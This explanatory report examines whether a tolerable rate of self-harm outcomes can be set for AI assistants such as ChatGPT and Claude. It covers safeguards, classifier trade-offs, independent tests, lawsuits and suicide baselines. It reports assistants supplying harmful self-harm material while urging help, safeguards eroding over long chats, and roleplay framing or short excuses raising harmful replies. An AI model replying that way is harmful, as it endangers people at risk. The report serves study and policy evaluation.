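# Setting a tolerable rate of self-harm outcomes for general-purpose AI assistants

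## What a tolerable rate is and why assistants raise the question

General-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that companies offer to the public for any task. Some users are thinking about suicide, and developers have built safeguards for those conversations, but none works every time. A tolerable rate of self-harm outcomes would be a stated frequency of harm from these failures that a developer or regulator will live with for the sake of the assistant's benefits, while still trying to lower it.

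The question comes up because assistants have so many users that even a very low failure rate would mean many failures a day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. As an illustration, those two figures together give 1.35 million people a week. If the assistant replied well to 99.9% of them, 1,350 would still get a bad reply each week, or about 70,000 over a year. How many of those replies would lead to an injury or a death is a separate and much harder question.

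*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. People use general-purpose assistants as health tools by default. When a new drug has a rare fatal side effect, an agency weighs the deaths against the benefits before the drug reaches patients. Assistants reached the public without such a review, so nobody has had to decide how much harm would be too much.

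### The terms

Self-harm is injury a person inflicts on themselves, with or without intent to die. Clinicians call it "non-suicidal self-injury" when that intent is absent. Suicide is death from self-harm with intent to die. Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a spectrum of risk that runs from self-injury without suicidal intent through passive ideation (wishing to be dead without meaning to act) to active ideation, planning, preparation and attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. The *SAFE-Teen* (2026) criteria for grading chatbots' conversations with adolescents similarly separate ideation, intent, preparation, attempt and non-suicidal self-injury.

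In this report, a self-harm outcome is an injury or a death. Suicidal thoughts do not count as outcomes, and neither do response failures, which are replies to a user at risk that fall short of a written standard, whether or not harm follows.

Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Risk assessments of any kind are poor predictors of real-world self-harm, according to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*. A developer therefore cannot treat the number of users in crisis as a measure of deaths, or identify beforehand the few conversations in which a failure would matter most.

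Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Expressing it as a rate requires a numerator (the events counted), a denominator (the people, conversations or hours in which the event could have happened) and a period. The choice of denominator can completely change how safe an assistant appears. In the illustration above, the 1,350 bad replies per week amount to one per thousand users showing signs of suicidal intent, or 1.5 per million users overall. Both figures are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would publish the second.

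### What happens when a user is at risk

The assistant's reply is the main safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and point them towards help such as a crisis line. Anthropic trains Claude to behave similarly and, on its own website, also gives the model standing instructions before each conversation.

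Trained replies go wrong in several known ways. The model may not recognise the risk, especially when the user is oblique. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, describes a test in which a model mistook a passive remark about death for a philosophical query and left out crisis resources. The model may also recognise the crisis but do too little. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's side. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In most of the conversations with a missing step, the model still offered some route to a human being, so the figure mainly measures incomplete help.

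Safeguards can also weaken over long conversations. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly points to a hotline when the user first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. Signs of risk can also be spread across separate chats, each harmless when read alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses this with the "safety summary", a short factual note that carries relevant context from one chat to later ones for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe responses in its cross-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. That is a relative gain on deliberately hard cases, and it does not show how many cases the model still misses.

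Automated systems called classifiers run alongside the model and scan messages for signs of risk or replies for forbidden content. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier had rated its severity too low.

Every classifier of this sort has a threshold, and moving it trades missed cases against false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It catches 1,425 people and misses 75. It also flags nearly 10,000 people who aren't at risk, so only about one flag in eight is right. A more sensitive setting would find some of the 75 but raise many more false alarms. Whoever chooses the setting therefore decides roughly how many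 people the system will miss, even if nobody writes the number down. This seems to me the strongest reason to think that developers already tolerate some rate of failure.

What happens after a conversation is flagged depends on the product. Claude's website shows a banner with crisis lines for the user's country and, according to Anthropic, a short personal safety plan that the user can fill in. The banner helps only users who act on it, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. They also report that for adolescents with depression and anxiety, a "warm handoff", in which one provider introduces the patient directly to the next, works significantly better than an electronic referral. OpenAI also reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This works only when the sensitive conversation is detected,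 and the safer models also fail sometimes.

Alerts to another person go furthest. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive a notification when ChatGPT's systems pick up signs of acute distress. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out an opt-in version:

- The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept.
- If automated monitoring flags a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.
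- Trained staff review the case, and OpenAI strives to do this in under an hour.
- If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message without any of the chat.

This doesn't help people who never enrol, and those without anyone they trust may be the least likely to enrol. An hour can also be too long.

Banners, rerouting and alerts all begin with automated detection, so a user whose ordinary-looking messages get past one detector may well get past the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three safeguards misses one case in ten. If the misses were independent, all three would fail together in one case in a thousand. In the worst case, they all miss the same cases and together still miss one in ten, no better than a single layer.

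A developer cannot avoid the problem by having the assistant end the conversation whenever suicide comes up, either. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself cause harm. Ending these conversations would lower the count of bad replies on some tests but leave people alone at a dangerous moment.

### Limits, goals and triggers

People who call for a "target" can mean a limit, a goal or a trigger. A limit is a level that must not be passed, with a consequence if it is, such as a fine or the withdrawal of a model. A goal is a level to work towards, and missing it means only that there is more work to do. A trigger is a level or event at which somebody must take a specified action, such as an outside review. The same number could be any of the three. A developer could also have a goal of zero and a limit above zero without contradiction, which some people who disagree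 about targets overlook.

China has the closest thing to a regulator's limit. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in effect since November 2025 and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Most of these are unrelated to self-harm, such as subversion and trade secrets, but one is endangering a person's physical or mental health. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and as few as 20 of them need to concern that risk. For example, a model that failed all 20 and passed the other 1,980 would score 99%, well above the required 90%. The standard therefore puts very little pressure on developers to reduce self-harm in particular.

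The industry consortium MLCommons sets a goal in its AILuminate benchmark, which tests for several hazards, including replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the top grade goes to systems that meet the "current ideal goal" of fewer than 0.1% violating responses. The lower grades are relative. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a "Good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference drawn from the best small open models, so the grade doesn't set an absolute level of safety.

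The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a draft Chinese rule that would require a human to take over a conversation if the user clearly brings up self-harm. This trigger responds to a single conversation, whereas one tied to a rate would respond to a pattern across many users and would require someone to count cases.

None of these numbers is a count of injuries or deaths. As of early December 2026, no developer or regulator appears to have published a numerical limit on self-harm outcomes. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of risk and how far it has cut bad replies, but it doesn't specify a level it would regard as tolerable or intolerable. Anthropic publishes the share of test conversations that Claude handles appropriately, without a pass mark. Its protocol for suicide and self-harm risk covers training, detection, referral and evaluation, but has no numerical target.

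American legislators have used other instruments. They introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). According to Hanson, laws in nearly a dozen states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis resources, but none sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation. Most of these laws also require operators to report how many referrals they make. That count leaves out people the system missed, so a fall in referrals could mean that fewer people are in distress or that the system is detecting fewer of them.

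The number may be missing partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a March 2026 workshop of AI companies, clinicians, and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm. Participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for each company to grade its own systems against its own criteria. They wanted a common benchmark, though it would still measure replies rather than outcomes.

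People who accept that safeguards will sometimes fail can take one of three positions. The first is to set a tolerable rate, because the choice of safeguards already implies one and the public should be able to see and contest it. The second is to aim only for zero, because publishing a tolerable rate would amount to permitting that much harm. The third is to judge developers by whether they took reasonable care, whatever the resulting rate. The state laws lean this way, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which calls for a legal duty of care.

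## What would be counted, and how often assistants respond badly

Anyone who wants to set a tolerable rate has to choose an event to count. There are six candidates between using an assistant and dying by suicide:

| Link | What someone would count | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People who turn to an assistant when distressed | The population, or all users |
| Disclosure of risk | Users or messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | Users in a week, or all messages |
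| Response failure | Replies that fall short of a written standard | Replies to users who disclosed a risk |
| Effect on the user | Users whom a reply made more likely to hurt themselves, or less likely to seek help | Users who got such a reply |
| Self-harm | Injuries, with or without intent to die | Users in a year |
| Death | Suicides | Users in a year |

Not every death follows this path. Some people never tell the assistant that anything is wrong, and others hurt themselves after receiving only good replies.

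The early events are far more common than the late ones. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or 192,000 per million, have asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 per million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) puts suicides worldwide at more than 720,000 a year, or a little under two per million people per week. As an illustration, if ChatGPT users died by suicide at that rate, nearly 900 would show explicit signs of planning or intent each week for every one who died.

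OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. This category is broader than the one behind the 0.15% figure, which covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The percentage is still lower because it is a share of messages rather than users, and even people in crisis send many messages about other things. OpenAI calls both figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot because these events are so rare.

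Counting disclosures also misses people who keep their thoughts to themselves. Glasner and colleagues studied 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety who used Sona, a mental health chatbot. In a questionnaire at the start, 133 reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Over the next 30 days, an automated scan of their conversations raised only 50 alerts, some of which may have come from the same person. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the questionnaire covered a wider range of thoughts than the scan, and people who had just reported such thoughts may have felt no need to do so again. Even so, a developer relying on conversations alone would have found well under half as many people.

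### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted him. OpenAI says that ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times.

Both accounts could be true, because they concern different events. If a developer counted referrals, these conversations would contain more than 100 successes. If it counted response failures and the family is right, every reply that assisted him would be a failure, regardless of how many referrals he received. If a user received 100 replies with a referral and one that gave dangerous help, over 99% of the replies would pass, though the one that failed might be the only one that mattered. A rate per user would handle this better, since it would record one user with at least one serious failure.

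As an outcome, the case counts as one associated death because he had used the assistant and died by suicide. Whether it is also an attributable death depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT, which the numbers of referrals and failures can't show.

### What OpenAI's failure figures mean

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on response failure come from three separate measurements, each with its own point of comparison:

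- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour 91% of the time, against 77% for the version released that August.
- Clinicians who graded replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model, in a sample of 630.
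- In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in the rate of responses that did not fully comply.

The automated test and the live estimate roughly agree. Failures in the test fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of about 61%, compared with an estimated 65% in live traffic. But OpenAI gave no starting level for live traffic, so the remaining failure rate can't be calculated. A 65% cut could have taken it from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

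The 9% from the automated test can't fill this gap, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies, so that models would still have room to improve. It says the error rates don't represent average traffic. To estimate the real-world rate from the test result, one would need to know how many real conversations are as hard as those in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the model fails 9% of conversations that hard and 0.1% of all other conversations with users at risk. The overall failure rate for at-risk users would be about 0.5% if one in 20 of their conversations were that hard, and about 0.14% if one in 200 were.

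A difficult test needn't overstate every kind of failure, however, because it contains only the situations its makers thought of, and real users will find others. The 9% also combines failures of very different severity. A reply counts against the model whenever it does not fully comply, so a slightly cold reply and a dangerous one could each count once.

### What independent tests add

Outside researchers mostly find that current assistants respond well when a user states the danger outright. The largest of their tests comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 model variants, released between May 2024 and July 2026, in over 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users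 more realistic. Transluce measured 14 behaviours and found that newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded badly when the user asked for creative writing or roleplay about suicide.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar split in tests of six major models by Mpathic, a Seattle company. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, likewise describes significant improvement in responses to explicit statements, but it also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

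Axios' *Study*, a news report on Transluce's evaluation, describes models that told a user to seek support while still supplying the harmful material the user had asked for. A test that only looks for a crisis line will therefore pass many bad replies. These replies are still better than supplying the material with no expression of concern, as older models more often did. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that "there are always going to be failures."

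#### The app and the model behind it

The same model can behave very differently depending on how people reach it. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 questions about suicide. It put each question to each chatbot 100 times through the ordinary website and 100 times through the programming interface, or API, which other companies use to build products, and collected 30,000 replies in March 2026. Clinicians had previously rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

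For the questions with the highest risk rating, the consumer apps answered directly 4.6% of the time and the models accessed through the API did so 24.8% of the time. For questions rated one level lower, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from what companies add around the model, and a third-party product built on the same model may lack it. But Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often in its app than through the API.

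The 4.6% rate depends heavily on one of the six questions in the highest band, which accounts for 125 of the apps' 138 direct answers. Without that question, the rate would have been about 0.5%. If this test were turned into a limit, changing one question could move a developer from failing to passing.

Counting direct answers doesn't measure harm, either. Cantor and colleagues counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on what the user had asked. A direct answer was appropriate when someone reported suicidal thoughts and wanted advice, but Grok's app gave an indirect one all 100 times, which would look like perfect caution in a count of direct answers. Of the 4,092 direct answers to questions in the two highest risk bands, 67.5% also pointed the user to a crisis service or a professional. Transluce observed the same mixture of help and harm, and the two sides in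 the Raine case describe it too.

#### After the user says no

Most tests stop once the assistant has recommended help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every recommendation, up to ten times. The researchers ran the script 150 times with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, 2,550 conversations in all.

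The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of the conversations, but they differed in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten. Nepal and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending it sooner.

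The failure rate in these conversations depends heavily on the standard. Only 0.3% fail if the assistant just has to recommend help in its first reply, but 73% fail if it must still be recommending help after ten refusals. The rate also depends on how much the assistant must do. DistressBench required the specific steps that clinicians had written down for each conversation, whereas Nepal and colleagues accepted any recommendation to contact a person or service, or to be near someone.

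It isn't obvious which chatbots behaved better. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated it, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Nepal and colleagues think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but they leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They also point out that suicide-prevention courses teach laypeople to find out what is keeping the person from getting help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about this.

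The study tested the models' responses through the API, without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps, such as the crisis banner on Claude's website. Users of the apps might see something different.

### An audit of real conversations

Simulations can't show how often real users encounter failures. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations that users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, had agreed to share. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

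An AI judge reviewed every conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier, which runs separately from the model, had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the rest and found 80 that did contain such a risk. In 77 of the 80, the model itself had offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent, so the audit found no case in which Ash missed a suicide risk.

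Three misses is 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 flagged ones, but a better denominator is the number of conversations that involved such risk. The psychologists decided that 264 of the flagged conversations did not, which leaves at most 536 and a miss rate of 0.56%. This is a minimum, since nobody read the conversations that the AI judge had passed over. The rule was also stricter for the second half of the sample, where psychologists saw a conversation only if the judge flagged it in three of its four readings, instead of one. With only three known misses, the true rate could also differ considerably by chance.

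The audit's results are encouraging for Ash but transfer poorly to general-purpose assistants. People come to Ash to talk about their mental health, and its makers trained the model on psychotherapy data. In ChatGPT or Gemini, a sign of risk may appear in the middle of a request for homework help. The audit also used a fairly lenient standard, counting a conversation as safe if crisis resources appeared, whatever else the reply contained.

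One of the three misses shows that a response can be counted as a failure without causing harm. Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm but did not give a hotline number, so the response failed the audit's standard. The user, who had received crisis resources a week before, later commented that the urge had gone away after the conversation.

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash's model and several versions of GPT-5 through published safety tests. GPT-5.2 responded safely all 2,000 times to a set of plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. But it gave a harmful response 29% of the time to ten self-harm and suicide prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The original GPT-5 had done so 12% of the time and GPT-5.1 44%, so newer versions weren't reliably safer. Ash's model started at 0.4% but rose to 10% when the tester added a short excuse for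 asking. The choice of test therefore determines whether GPT-5.2 appears flawless or dangerous. All these results also come from tests through the API, where Cantor and colleagues found the weakest protection.

### Disagreement about what a good reply is

To count response failures, someone has to write a standard and someone has to apply it. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so the verdict on roughly one reply in four depended on who was reading. Some of the agreement will also have been chance, since two people who each rejected half the replies at random would still agree half the time.

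Graders agree much more often when the question is narrow. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed in 97% of cases on whether a conversation contained a risk and whether crisis resources had appeared. Human raters in the study by Cantor and colleagues also agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was direct. But these questions leave out much of what makes a reply good, such as whether it sounds caring or addresses the person's reasons for not calling anyone.

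This makes a single failure rate hard to define. If it covers the overall quality of replies, it will partly reflect the choice of graders, and a developer could improve it by finding more lenient ones. An assistant may score well on a rate limited to what graders can agree on by attaching a hotline number to everything. Counting the gravest failures separately, such as supplying dangerous information to someone who has disclosed intent, seems more promising. Clinicians would probably agree on these more easily than on questions of tone, but that is a guess, because OpenAI's published agreement figures aren't broken down by severity.

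### What users report

Surveys can pick up bad experiences that testers never thought to simulate. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study online harms to young people, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review for paediatricians, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, which is the survey's best-known result. The original paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, is less definite. It reports that 14.7% "were exposed to" self-harm messages and 13.0% to suicidal ones. The abstract lists "promotion of self-harm or violence" among the experiences surveyed, so the question may well have been about encouragement, but "exposed to" could cover a good deal more.

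It is also unclear whether the 14.7% is a share of chatbot users or of all the teenagers surveyed, about 60% of whom had ever used a chatbot. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, the press release for the study, describes the overall level of harm in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of everyone surveyed. About 307 teenagers reported exposure to self-harm messages if the 14.7% is a share of users, or about 510 if it is a share of everyone surveyed.

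Answers like these show that many young people remember such an experience, but they don't establish what the chatbot wrote, which product it was, or what the teenager had asked for. The figures include companion apps as well as general-purpose assistants. Boys and heterosexual teenagers were more likely to report many of the harms, which the researchers call counterintuitive given earlier work on online risk. One possible explanation is that some respondents were joking, which is a known problem in anonymous surveys of teenagers and can badly inflate the figures for uncommon experiences.

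Even if every answer was accurate, 14.7% would be compatible with a very low failure rate per conversation. Suppose a teenager has had 500 conversations with chatbots, each with a 0.03% chance of containing such a message. The chance that the teenager has seen at least one is about 14%. A developer could truthfully report that 99.97% of conversations contained no such message, even though about one in seven of its young users had seen one.

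### The missing step from a bad reply to an injury

There is very little evidence on how bad replies affect the people who receive them. Nagata and colleagues conclude that current research does not show that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most of the studies they reviewed measured chatbot use and mental health at the same time, so they can't tell whether chatbot use worsened people's mental health or whether people who were already struggling used chatbots more. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. However, that study only concerned dependence, and a single dangerous reply could harm someone who isn't dependent on AI.

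Following users up is possible but difficult. Glasner and colleagues sent the questionnaire again after 30 days, and 83 of the 133 people who had first reported thoughts of death or self-harm completed it. Of these, 45 no longer reported any. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have improved without Sona, and the 50 who didn't answer may have been doing worse. Clinicians also tried to contact all 172 people who triggered an alert, usually within minutes, but reached only 73. A general-purpose assistant often has much less information about its users and has no clinicians waiting to call them.

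For now, response failure is the step closest to injury or death that researchers can measure in large numbers, and even that measurement depends on the test and the standard. People care about the injuries and deaths themselves. Estimating them from the number of bad replies would require knowing how often a bad reply leads to an injury or death that would not otherwise have happened, and none of these studies estimates that. In the earlier illustration of 70,000 bad replies a year, there would be 70 deaths if one reply in 1,000 led to a death, and fewer than one if one in 100,000 did.

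Some failures must also be far more likely than others to cause harm. Leaving out a hotline number that the user has already seen is unlikely to matter much, but giving dangerous information to someone who has just disclosed a plan could be fatal. A developer that eliminated most of the minor failures but none of the serious ones would report a large improvement, yet might prevent very few deaths.

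## How many deaths would have happened without the assistant

In any group of several hundred million people, tens of thousands will die by suicide every year, whatever software they use. We can therefore tell little about the harm an assistant does from the number of users who died by suicide alone. That number has to be compared with a baseline, the rate of self-harm expected in the same people without the assistant or with a named alternative. An associated death is a suicide by someone who had used the assistant, whatever its cause. An attributable death is a suicide that would not have happened when it did without the assistant.

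Suppose an assistant has 800 million users, about as many as ChatGPT had each week in late 2025. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If the users die by suicide at that rate and the assistant has no effect on anyone, about 72,000 of them will still die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. These would all be associated deaths, but not attributable ones.

### Altman's estimate

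According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September 2025 interview that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide. If 10% of them use ChatGPT, he said, about 1,500 a week may have talked to it and died anyway, and "we probably didn't save their lives."

The two figures agree because both come from multiplying the number of suicides worldwide by the share of the world's people who use ChatGPT, about 10%. Altman started from a slightly high weekly total, since 720,000 deaths a year is closer to 14,000 a week.

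Altman's 1,500 is therefore a rough estimate of associated deaths, not a count, and it assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everybody else. It doesn't show how many of these people ever mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, and many may only have used it for work or homework. It also doesn't show how many would have lived if ChatGPT had replied better or had not existed. And it can't include anyone whose life ChatGPT saved, because it starts from people who died.

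### How good the world rate is

The newest global data support a suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's statement *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives 727,000 deaths in 2021 and an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000, down from 9.0 in 2019. The World Health Organization has not yet published estimates for later years. An advantage of using the 2021 rate is that it can't include any effect of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

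The data behind the rate are weaker than its precision suggests. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, only 86 of the 183 countries covered have death records good enough to use directly. WHO models the rates for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. WHO also thinks under-reporting and misclassification are probably worse for suicide than for most other causes of death.

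A world average may also be the wrong rate for a particular assistant's users. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) reports a US rate of 14.1 per 100,000 in 2023. If all 800 million users died by suicide at about that rate, there would be roughly 112,000 expected deaths a year instead of 72,000. Rates differ even more between groups, from 5.5 per 100,000 for women aged 15 to 24 to 29.8 for men aged 25 to 44, so one would expect 55 deaths a year among a million of those women and 298 among a million of those men. A developer that doesn't know its users' age and sex could easily get its baseline wrong by more than the size of any effect it hopes to find.

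### From expected deaths to attributable deaths

The relative risk is the suicide rate of users with the assistant, divided by the rate the same people would have had without it. A relative risk of 1 means no overall effect. The number of attributable deaths is then:

attributable deaths = expected deaths × (relative risk − 1)

For the 72,000 expected deaths in the illustration, this gives:

| Relative risk | Attributable deaths a year | Per million users a year |
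|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −720 (fewer deaths) | −0.9 |
| 1.001 | +72 | +0.09 |
| 1.01 | +720 | +0.9 |

Nobody has measured the relative risk for any assistant, so these values only illustrate how the number of deaths depends on it. A relative risk of 1.001 would mean 72,072 deaths instead of 72,000, and nobody could detect the 72 additional deaths in existing statistics.

Suppose a regulator tolerated one suicide attributable to an assistant per ten million users a year. With 800 million users, the limit would be 80 deaths a year, or a relative risk of about 1.0011. To enforce it directly, the regulator would have to detect an increase of about a tenth of one percent in the users' suicide rate.

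The formula also gives only the net effect. A relative risk of 1 could mean that the assistant affected nobody, or that it led to 500 deaths and prevented 500 others. Subtracting lives saved from lives lost assumes, without argument, that one can offset the other, which is a moral question.

### Why users are not a sample of the population

People who use assistants and people who don't would probably have different suicide rates even if assistants had no effect, so comparing the two groups may not give the true relative risk. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among daily users of generative AI. The survey can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first, but the study of Chinese adolescents that Nagata and colleagues describe suggests that distress sometimes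 comes first.

According to *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress use it for mental health support, compared with nearly a third of adult users overall.

Suppose users' suicide rate is 10% above the average for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Anyone who compared them with the general population would find 7,200 more deaths than expected, and might blame the assistant for all of them. That is ten times as many as a relative risk of 1.01 would add. Conversely, if users were more likely than other people to have jobs and close friends, their low suicide rate could hide real harm. Researchers can adjust for differences they know about, such as age or a diagnosis, but an unnoticed difference of 1% would be enough to hide the effects in the table above.

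#### People who disclose suicidal thoughts

The problem is much worse for users who tell an assistant that they are suicidal. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that in 2024, 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one. The country had 48,824 suicides that year. If everyone who died had belonged to the group with a plan, about 1% of that group would have died within the year, roughly 75 times the rate for the whole population. This is a rough ceiling, since some of those who died were children or had made no plan. It is of the same order as the rate Litman gave for people at high risk, of whom he said three or four in a hundred die over a couple of years.

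At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, 1.2 million of 800 million users would show explicit signs of planning or intent each week. If that 1% applied to them, one would expect about 245 to die in the same week, compared with two at the world rate. A regulator who used the world rate as the baseline for this group would therefore see far more deaths than expected, even if every reply had been perfect. If the true risk were only a tenth as high, the expected number of deaths would still be more than ten times the number at the world rate.

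Psychotherapy raises the same difficulty. Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health until 2015, writes in *Chatbot Safety* that roughly half of the Americans who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder. He expects that some chatbot users will die by suicide, just as some therapy patients do, and thinks the important question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), published by Speaking of Suicide, the social worker Stacey Freedenthal cites a study in which about 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the previous week. That would be nearly 5,000 people a year. Few would conclude that therapy had caused those deaths, because people at risk are more likely to see therapists.

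A high baseline rate of suicide doesn't excuse a dangerous reply. A therapist who encouraged a patient to attempt suicide would be at fault no matter how many patients die under good care. Freedenthal also doesn't excuse companies whose products are reckless or negligent.

### What single cases can establish

Freedenthal counted 11 suicides that news reports had linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025. On the illustrative figures above, ChatGPT alone would have that many associated deaths in less than an hour and a half. The known cases are thus a tiny part of all associated deaths. They are also unusual, since most became public because relatives found the conversations and thought the replies had done harm.

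The number of attributable deaths could be higher than 11, because most families may never look at the chats, and a harmful reply may leave no obvious trace in what they find. It could also be lower, because even a terrible reply may not have changed what happened.

Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. As in the Raine case, we can't tell from the chats whether this associated death was also attributable. Without ChatGPT, she might have told someone who could have helped, or she might have told nobody. Freedenthal cites one study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let others know, directly or indirectly, that they were considering it.

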